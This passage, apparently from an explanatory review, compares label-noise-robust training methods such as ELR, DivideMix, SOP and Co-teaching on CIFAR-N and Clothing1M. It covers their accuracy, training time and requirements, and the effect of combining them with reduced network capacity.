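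The best like-for-like evidence therefore comes from comparisons within a single paper that add one component at a time, such as the regularizer table above and the ELR+ test of weight averaging, second networks and mixup. Comparing DivideMix with ordinary training is less informative about label noise, because DivideMix also adds a second network, mixup and training on unlabelled pictures.

### Results on real label errors

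Labeling errors from people and web searches are less regular than planted noise. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the CIFAR pictures with new labels from human workers. In the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N, a picture gets a wrong label if any of three workers gave it one. Clothing1M has a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text. About 38.5% of these labels are wrong. The table gives test accuracies published between 2020 and 2023. SOP+ is SOP with two further regularizers.

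| Method | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7% | 55.5% | 69.1% |
| ELR | 83.6% | 58.9% | 72.9% |
| ELR+ | 91.1% | 66.7% | 74.8% |
| DivideMix | – | – | 74.8% |
| SOP | – | – | 73.5% |
| SOP+ | 93.2% | 67.8% | – |
| Regularizer of Cheng and colleagues | 88.7% | 60.8% | 73.5% |

All the methods beat ordinary training, but the gains on Clothing1M are less than six points. The rows are not fully comparable. On the CIFAR sets, SOP+ used an 18-layer network and most of the others used a 34-layer one, while the regularizer started from an encoder pretrained without labels. On Clothing1M, ordinary training from an encoder pretrained this way reached 70.90%. Balancing the classes raised this to 72.95%, and then adding the regularizer raised it only to 73.48%.

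These image networks are small by 2026 standards, so the methods may rank differently on current models. The size of the gains is more reliable than the ranking.

### Why practitioners usually keep the network large

On CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels changed, the regularizer of Cheng and colleagues improved accuracy by 23.5 points over ordinary training, while the smaller ResNet18 outperformed ResNet50 by only 6.8. The two tests used different networks and settings, but this is one of the few papers that test both approaches on the same noise.

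Another reason to use these methods is that a practitioner who downloads a pretrained model cannot easily change its width, but can freeze its encoder, change its loss or stop its training early. As the frozen encoder example shows, good features can make most of the wrong labels harmless even when the trained part of the network is tiny.

Keeping the network large also avoids a search over sizes, although the saving depends on the method. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured total training times on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, using one graphics processor:

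| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.9 |
| SOP | 1.0 |
| SOP+ | 2.1 |
| ELR+ | 2.3 |
| DivideMix | 5.4 |

Ordinary training at eight sizes would take at most about seven hours if the largest network took 0.9 hours. SOP with known settings clearly takes less time. But trying all four values of λᵤ for DivideMix would take about 22 hours, so searching over sizes can be faster than tuning a complicated robust method.

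Robust methods differ in what a practitioner has to know or supply:

| Method | Noise rate | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Not needed | Validation labels and a clear early-learning phase |
| GCE | Not needed | A suitable q |
| ELR | Not needed | Mostly correct targets before memorization begins |
| DivideMix | Rough idea helps | A small validation set, and losses that separate right from wrong labels |
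| SOP | Affects the best settings | Errors in a minority of labels |
| Regularizer | Not needed | Good self-supervised features |
| Frozen encoder | Needed to decide whether to freeze | A good encoder and roughly symmetric noise |

Some older methods need much more information about the label noise. Forward correction, for example, adjusts the loss using the probability that each class is mislabeled as each other class. Li, Socher and Hoi note that these probabilities are hard to estimate correctly. In the ELR comparison on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, forward correction reached 39.19% accuracy, compared with 58.72% for ordinary training.

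Robust methods can also partly separate wrong labels from rare but correct ones. A size limit makes all isolated labels harder to fit, whereas the regularizer of Cheng and colleagues acts most strongly on a label that conflicts with those of similar pictures. DivideMix keeps the pictures whose labels it rejects, so a rare picture can still contribute to training if the networks predict its class correctly.

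These methods are far from completely separating wrong labels from correct ones, because most of them treat a label as suspicious when the network predicts it poorly. They can also lower accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, Co-teaching, which trains two networks only on examples with low loss, reached 73.46% accuracy, while ordinary training reached 76.70%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many pictures per class, Co-teaching did slightly better than ordinary training. This pattern would be expected if selection discards rare correct examples, though the experiment did not test that directly. ELR+ did better than ordinary training on both clean datasets, but it also benefited from mixup and a second network.

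Average accuracy can hide such losses. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that guessed labels in semi-supervised learning can affect groups unequally. DivideMix also relies on guessed labels, so its accuracy on rare classes needs to be checked separately too.

### Combining a robust method with lower capacity

Practitioners can combine several of these methods. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) combines SOP with TRAM++, a method that uses information available only during training, such as who labelled a picture. The combination outperformed either method alone on every dataset tested. Cheng and colleagues' regularizer also improved results with most of the loss functions they tried it with.

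Limiting capacity can be combined with robust training. Xue and colleagues got gains from removing random weights under several robust methods, including DivideMix on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise and ELR on the car photographs with about 70% wrong labels. Because robust training can also strengthen the final ascent, network size may matter more with these methods than without them.

Xue and colleagues suggest random removal as a baseline for more elaborate methods. They describe a 2020 method that divides a network's weights into two groups during training, updating one and shrinking the other towards zero. Part of its benefit may come simply from training fewer weights. If so, researchers who propose a new way to select weights should first show that it beats random selection.

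The evidence for combining the approaches is more about density than width, and it comes from a few datasets with heavy noise. The best density varies with the noise and the amount of data, so practitioners who want the extra gain have to tune density as well as the robust method's settings.
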